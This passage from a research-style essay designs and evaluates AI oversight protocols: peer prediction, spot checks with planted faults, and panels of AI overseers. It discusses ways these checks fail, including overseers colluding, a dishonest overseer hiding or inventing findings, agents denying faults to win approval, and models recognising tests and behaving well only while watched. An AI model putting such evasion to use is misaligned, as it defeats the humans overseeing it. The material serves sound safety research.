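For a model, "payment" can mean a training reward or only a score described in a prompt. The model may ignore such a score, as Galanis's trading agents seemed to do. If the company uses the score only to rank finished answers, the model has no incentive, but the ranking may still be useful.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction to train and rank models. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then estimates it again after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new estimate to the old one. If the second participant's answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, that participant scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

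In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones, without using an answer key. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on an AI judge's verdicts worked less well, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge. In a separate test, judges did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100 times.

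These results are encouraging for weak overseers, but the participants had little chance to collude. Only one of the four that supplied the training answers had instructions to deceive, so a lie usually had to predict honest answers to score well. Qiu and colleagues' proofs cover only the case where a single model starts lying while the others stay honest, and the researchers leave collusion as an open problem.

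Training could produce something like collusion without any communication. If all the overseers are copies of one model, each update changes all of them together, so they may jointly shift towards answers that earn them all more, such as the £10 for always saying "harmful". The proof that one overseer can't gain by lying alone offers little protection against this.

### Paying for a few full answers

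With *spot checks*, overseers gain nothing by agreeing on a false answer. The company pays for a full investigation of a few randomly chosen cases and rewards each overseer according to how well its answer matches the result. Overseers don't know in advance which cases will be checked.

When harm is rare, rewarding accuracy alone can favour an overseer that ignores the evidence. In the example with 10 harmful changes in 1,000, an overseer that always says "harmless" is right 99% of the time, while one that reads the evidence is right only 95% of the time because of its false alarms. Suppose instead that an overseer loses £100 for each missed harm that a check exposes and £1 for each false alarm. The overseer that always says "harmless" then loses an average of £1 per check, and the one that reads the evidence loses 38p. But if the company checks one change in 20, reading saves the overseer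 only 3p per change, which may be less than the reading costs.

Planting faults makes the checks much more effective. If half of the checked cases contain a harmful fault that the company planted, reading saves the overseer about £34 per check, or £1.70 per change. The company also knows the answer in those cases without a full reading. Planting faults works only if the overseers can't tell planted faults from real ones.

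Adding peer prediction to spot checks may not help. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, for a broad set of schemes, making honesty the best-paying equilibrium takes at least as many spot checks with peer prediction as without it. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) is more favourable to peer prediction. It rates each scheme by the share of cases a company would have to spot-check to do equally well, from 0 for random payment to 1 for checking everything. It notes that savings could be considerable when the truth is expensive to establish. The rating helps compare costs, but a company whose overseers are copies of one model should give more weight to the risk that they coordinate.

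The payment company should therefore base rewards on spot checks and planted faults, and use peer-prediction scores only to pick extra cases for a full reading. It should still check a random sample of the cases that every overseer called "harmless". If it checked only disagreements, overseers could avoid every check by always agreeing.

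## How to test an oversight protocol as a laboratory experiment

In the payment company's candidate protocol, three overseers each commit to a verdict, submit word-for-word lists of findings, search their own sources for anything on the others' lists, and then give a second verdict. The parts worked in separate experiments, with different models and mostly short texts, so the company can't assume that they work together. A research team can test whether they do the way economists test markets and juries, by handing out the evidence, knowing the right answer in advance, and changing one thing at a time.

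### Building the cases

The team starts with real software changes that it has good reason to think harmless, and adds the evidence itself. One family of cases uses the two-prefix example. The accounts exempt from the fraud check share one prefix, either 98 or 99, and so do the accounts that receive real payments. Of the four possible combinations, the two with matching prefixes are harmful. Neither the code reader nor the log reader, working alone, can do better than guess. Unlike Galanis's markets, these cases also expose a habit of always giving the same answer, because that answer will be wrong half the time.

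Next, the team checks that the cases work by giving all three sources to one judge and a single source to each of several others. For the tasks that GPT-4.1 wrote for HiddenBench, Li and colleagues required accuracy of at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with only some of them. The 20% limit made sense because each task had at least three options and the shared facts pointed to a wrong one. With only two verdicts, a judge who always says "harmless" is right half the time. The payment team should therefore apply these limits only to the harmful cases, requiring a judge with all three sources to flag at least 80% of them and a judge with one source to flag at most 20%. A judge with all three sources should also flag at most 20% of the harmless cases.

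Li and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to imagine removing each private fact in turn and confirm that the answer was no longer certain. The payment team can test this directly by deleting the exemption from the code and running the judge again. If the judge still flags the change, something else in the files reveals the answer.

Some cases will pass these checks by luck. A judge that is right about a case 70% of the time has a 38% chance of being right in at least eight of ten runs. After choosing the cases, the team should run the judges again and calculate its benchmarks from the new runs only. It needs separate benchmarks for each model. HiddenBench used only GPT-4.1 to filter its cases, and when the 15 models were given all the facts, their accuracy ranged from 43.5% to 98.1%.

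The 80% and 20% limits don't suit additive evidence. For that, the team could give each overseer three independent clues, each pointing to the right answer two times in three. An overseer that follows the majority of its own clues is right 74% of the time, and a judge that follows the majority of all nine is right 86% of the time. The team can calculate these figures in advance and check whether its judges reach them.

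### The share of the gap closed

A protocol's accuracy means little without the two benchmarks, so the main measure combines all three:

share of the gap closed = (protocol accuracy − partial-evidence accuracy) / (full-evidence accuracy − partial-evidence accuracy)

A protocol scores 0 if it does no better than an overseer with part of the evidence, and 1 if it reaches the pooled benchmark. On the three HiddenBench tasks that people also tried, GPT-4.1 scores (0.233 − 0.008) / (0.733 − 0.008), or 0.31.

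| Group | Tasks | Part of the evidence | After discussion | All the evidence | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 0.59 |

A report should give the accuracies as well as the share of the gap that discussion closed. People and Gemini 2.5 Pro closed similar shares, but the people were still wrong most of the time. Li and colleagues called a model's collective reasoning strong if the model scored over 80% with all the facts and discussion closed more than 40% of the gap. That standard is too low for oversight, because with benchmarks of 20% and 90%, a protocol could meet it and be right only about 48% of the time.

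The share also becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If judges score 80% with part of the evidence and 85% with all of it, a chance change of two percentage points in the protocol's accuracy moves the share by 0.4.

The team should count missed harms and false alarms separately. Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless changes, one protocol might miss 30 harms and raise 10 false alarms, while another misses 10 and raises 30. Both are right 80% of the time, but a payment company would probably prefer the second. The team should also count confident errors, such as wrong verdicts that the panel considered at least 90% likely to be right, because the company is least likely to check those. Finally, the team should record how much money, time and human attention each case takes.

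### A single overseer with the same compute

Three overseers who exchange messages use far more computing than one who answers once, and a single model also improves when it gets several attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed Choi and colleagues' debates across 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, debate 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7%, although the vote needs less computing than debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system had beaten one quick answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times.

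The team doesn't need to give the protocol and its control exactly equal computing, which is hard to do. *PACE* credits a protocol with a gain only if it beats a control that used at least as much computing, and rules out a gain if a control that used no more computing did at least as well.

Suppose each of three overseers reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,000. In a second round, each reads its own 3,000 again plus two messages of 1,000, and writes another 1,000. The first round uses 12,000 tokens and the second 18,000, as many as 7.5 separate answers of 4,000 tokens. In general, for K overseers, T rounds, and answers that make up a fraction r of the tokens in one separate answer, the equivalent number is

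KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here that is 6 + 6 × 0.25, or 7.5. The panel has a gain over that control if it beats a vote among nine separate answers, and no gain if a vote among seven does as well as the panel.

The result can depend on what the team counts when it compares systems. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) matches systems on the total amount of text the agents write, including hidden reasoning and messages to one another. Overseers of payment software would read much more than they write, so the team should also count what they read. If the team uses different models, it should compare their prices too.

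This control should have two versions. In one, the single overseer has only part of the evidence, which shows what extra thinking can achieve without pooling. In the other, it reads all the evidence. If the overseer in the second version does as well as the panel, the company needs the panel only where no one is allowed to read everything.

Recent results suggest that this second version will be hard to beat. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on multi-step questions when both had the same budget for reasoning. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team with two to three times the computing only tied with one agent, at 73.9%. But Tran and Kiela's theory predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent uses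 a long text badly. The payment team should therefore place the same key facts in short and very long records to test whether the panel's advantage grows with length.

### Other controls

Averaging the overseers' separate verdicts shows what the protocol could achieve without communication. In a forced-disclosure control, a program passes every overseer's evidence to all the others. If the protocol falls short of this control, the overseers are probably leaving out facts that matter. If forced disclosure also falls short of the pooled benchmark, the overseers have trouble using the facts even when they have them all.

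A placebo control tests whether the content of the messages matters. The overseers follow the same steps but receive findings from a different case. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a control on hidden profiles. Debate among agents with split evidence beat a vote that used less computing. That comparison alone would have made debate look successful, but debate did worse than the placebo and worse than random guessing among four options.

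To learn which parts of the protocol are necessary, the team removes the secret first verdict, the lists of findings, or the second search, one at a time. Li and colleagues did this with InfoDelphi, their forecasting system. Removing the second round raised its average error (the Brier score) from 0.1647 to 0.1698, and replacing arguments with bare probabilities raised it to 0.1687. Neither increase was statistically significant, so even 250 questions were too few to establish that these parts helped.

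The team also needs to test its own procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares two samples from the same model, which have no true difference, and also uses controls with a known effect. The payment team can do the same by running one protocol twice under two names, and by running a version in which one overseer is given the answer. The analysis should find no difference in the first test and a large one in the second.

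### Varying the evidence, the members and the models

A protocol may work in one setting and fail in another, so the team should test each one in all eight combinations of three factors: additive or complementary evidence, an honest or partly dishonest panel, and copies of one model or different models. Testing each factor separately would miss important combinations. For example, a panel of different models might beat a panel of copies on additive evidence but do no better on complementary evidence if all its members overlook the exemption.

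In a dishonest panel, one overseer has instructions to get harmful changes approved. Honest members of both honest and dishonest panels should receive the same warning that a colleague might be lying. Otherwise the experimenters can't separate the effect of the lie from the effect of the warning, or see how many honest reports members disregard out of suspicion.

Which member lies also matters. If the only code reader hides the exemption, no rule for combining reports can recover it, and the pooled benchmark for the honest members falls to the accuracy of a guess. The experiment should include a version with a second code reader, and versions in which the liar omits a finding, invents one, or dismisses another member's finding as ordinary.

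When comparing a panel of copies of one model with a panel of different models, the team should match the members' individual accuracy across the panels, or include a panel of copies of each model in the mix. It should also rotate which model gets which source. Galanis kept each model of a mixed team in the same trading position throughout, so the effect of the mix is hard to separate from the effect of trading order.

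### Testing whether honesty pays

A judge can be highly accurate without providing any oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who always believes the AI. In the paper's mathematics test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right just as often.

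They propose the *agent score difference*, which measures whether a protocol rewards truth over deception. The experimenters run each question twice, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. They then compare how strongly the judge believes it:

agent score difference = ln(belief in the true answer when the agent defends it) − ln(belief in the false answer when the agent defends that)

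If the judge assigns 80% probability to a truthful agent's answer and 60% to a lying agent's, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or 0.29. The difference is zero for the judge who always believes the AI, because that judge assigns the same probability to a lie as to the truth.

In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a related score with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. A judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, and one who heard a single one-sided argument scored 1.23. When the judge could question the one-sided agent, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, perhaps because the conversation gave the agent more chances to mislead the judge.

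For the payment company, however, a positive score isn't enough. Suppose a change is harmful. The panel puts the probability of "harmless" at 20% if the agent admits the harm and at 60% if the agent denies it. The score difference is again 0.29, so an agent that wants to be believed should tell the truth. But an agent that wants approval should lie, because lying triples the probability of "harmless". The team should therefore also report how much a denial raises the chance of approval.

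The average score can hide a few cases in which lying works very well, and one of those may be enough for a disaster. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well. They also warn that such tests use models that lie because the experimenters tell them to. A model with its own reasons to deceive might lie differently.

### Why runs of one model are not independent

Suppose the protocol gets six cases right that the control gets wrong, and the control gets two right that the protocol gets wrong. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. If the team then runs every case ten times, with settings that always produce the same answers, the split becomes 60 to 20 and the same calculation gives less than 0.01%, although the team has learned nothing new. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a similar limiting case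 to show why the team can't treat repeated runs as separate observations.

Repeated runs still help average out a model's randomness. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. More runs could never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a few runs per case, the team should spend its budget on new cases.

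Cases from the same family aren't independent either. By the formula for effective votes, 200 cases in families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, count as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 80 independent cases. Miller found that on real benchmarks with related questions, allowing for such clusters could triple the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average).

A claim about AI overseers in general also requires enough different teams. Galanis had only 12 teams in his January markets, so he grouped the markets by team in his analysis. When he treated the markets as independent, four more effects became statistically significant, including the effect of giving agents feedback. The payment team might have enough cases to show that the protocol works for one model, but too few models to tell whether it would work for another.

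The wording of the instructions is another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a re-evaluation in which 31% of the hypotheses that researchers tested with AI-labelled data led to wrong conclusions when the model or prompt changed. The team should test every protocol with several versions of its instructions, because a single version might happen to suit one protocol better. Ignoring this variation makes results look too precise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises work by Messing (2026), which found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If they are half the correct size, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time does so only 67% of the time.

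### How large the experiment must be

Every protocol should judge the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. If two protocols' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them case by case halves the variance of the difference.

Suppose the team expects the protocol to catch a harm that the control misses in 20% of harmful cases, and the control to catch one that the protocol misses in 10%. The protocol's advantage is then 10 percentage points. To have a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs 3.242² × (0.3 − 0.1²) / 0.1², or about 305 independent harmful cases. The 3.242 is the sum of 1.960, for the significance level, and 1.282, for the 90% chance.

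With only 100 harmful cases and the same amount of disagreement, the team could reliably detect a difference only if it were about 17 points or more, so a result of "no significant difference" would not rule out an important improvement. The team should report the smallest detectable effect next to every null result, as Galanis did. His market experiment could have detected an average effect of public comments as small as 7% of the standard deviation of the error, so that null result is informative. But in the hard version of his puzzle, the smallest detectable effect of telling agents to plan ahead was larger than the typical error, so the test would probably have missed the effect even if the instruction had removed all of that error.

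To show that a cheaper protocol is as good as a more expensive one, the team needs to decide in advance how large a difference it would tolerate, say five points, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller.

Before the main runs, the team should publish the main outcome measure, the number of cases, the instructions, the model versions, the planned analysis and the rules for excluding failed runs. Otherwise it could pick whichever comparisons came out well. With 20 independent comparisons and no true differences, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison.

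A second team should then repeat the experiment. Corgnet and colleagues used this formula to decide how many sessions they needed to replicate Plott and Sunder's markets:

sample size multiple = (3.242 / z)²

Here z is the size of the original effect divided by its standard error. The main results on prices and profits had a z of 1.866, so the replication needed about three times the original sample. Another result needed 3.8 times the original sample, so the team ran four times as many sessions, but the finding still failed to replicate. The formula assumes that the original estimate was correct. If the true effect is half as large, the main results need about 12 times the original sample.

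### From the laboratory to the payment company

A model may know a puzzle's answer from its training data, and newer models may have read HiddenBench's tasks because they are public. Li and colleagues wrote two versions of the village evacuation story with different facts, so that the right answer is North Hill in one and West City in the other. A model that remembers only one answer will fail the other version. The payment team can likewise change the prefixes and the rule that connects them, and keep some families of cases secret to test later models.

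Overseers might also recognise a test and work harder than usual, or a dishonest model might behave well until the test is over. The team can check how recognisable its test cases are by mixing them with real changes and asking another model to pick out the planted ones. If that model does better than chance, the cases need more work. Even if it doesn't, a more capable overseer might still be able to tell them apart.

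Results also become outdated as new models are released. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play both the overseer and the system trying to get past it. In a game where the attacker hid a flaw in a program, attackers' scores rose faster with general ability than overseers' did, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a flaw that worked. They were no better at hiding a working flaw. In debate, judges' scores rose with general ability, while debaters' scores stayed about the same. The payment team should likewise test several overseers against several agents and report how the results change with the difference in ability. It should repeat the main comparisons whenever the company changes a model.

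Invented cases are cleaner than real ones, but the company could also use past software changes with known outcomes. It could fix the documents in advance, as in InfoDelphi's test, and then divide the same evidence in different ways. However, its records contain only harms somebody noticed, and some changes it considers harmless may not be. The company could avoid the first problem by planting faults in real logs, though these may be simpler than real faults. The result is more convincing if invented and real cases favour the same protocol.

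The team should treat findings about people as predictions to test on AI overseers. People break information cascades and tell more of the truth than theory predicts, but AI overseers may do neither. If it can afford to, the team should also give some of the same cases to groups of people.

### Results that would count against the protocol

The team should write down its predictions before seeing any results. The thresholds below are examples, and the company should set its own based on the harm it is worried about.

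| Treatment | Prediction if the protocol works | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary evidence, honest overseers | Closes at least 80% of the gap | Does no better than averaging separate verdicts |
| Additive evidence, honest overseers | At least matches the average of separate verdicts | Misses more harms than that average, because overseers copy one another |
| One overseer reads everything, with no more compute than the panel | Panel comes within five points | Single overseer is clearly better, so the panel is useful only where access is restricted |
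| A program discloses all the evidence | Protocol comes within five points and costs less | Protocol is far behind, because overseers still omit key facts |
| No lists of findings | Accuracy falls on complementary cases | Accuracy stays the same, so the lists are not the reason for any success |
| Findings from a different case | Accuracy falls to the level of separate verdicts | Accuracy stays the same, so the content of the findings does not matter |
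| One dishonest overseer, with a second reader of the same source | Missed harms rise by less than five points | One liar can get most harmful changes approved |
| Different models instead of copies, with equal individual accuracy | The whole panel misses fewer harms | The whole panel misses just as many |
| The payment agent denies a fault instead of admitting it | Approval becomes no more likely | Denial makes approval more likely |
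| A more capable payment agent | Missed harms stay about the same | Missed harms rise with each release |
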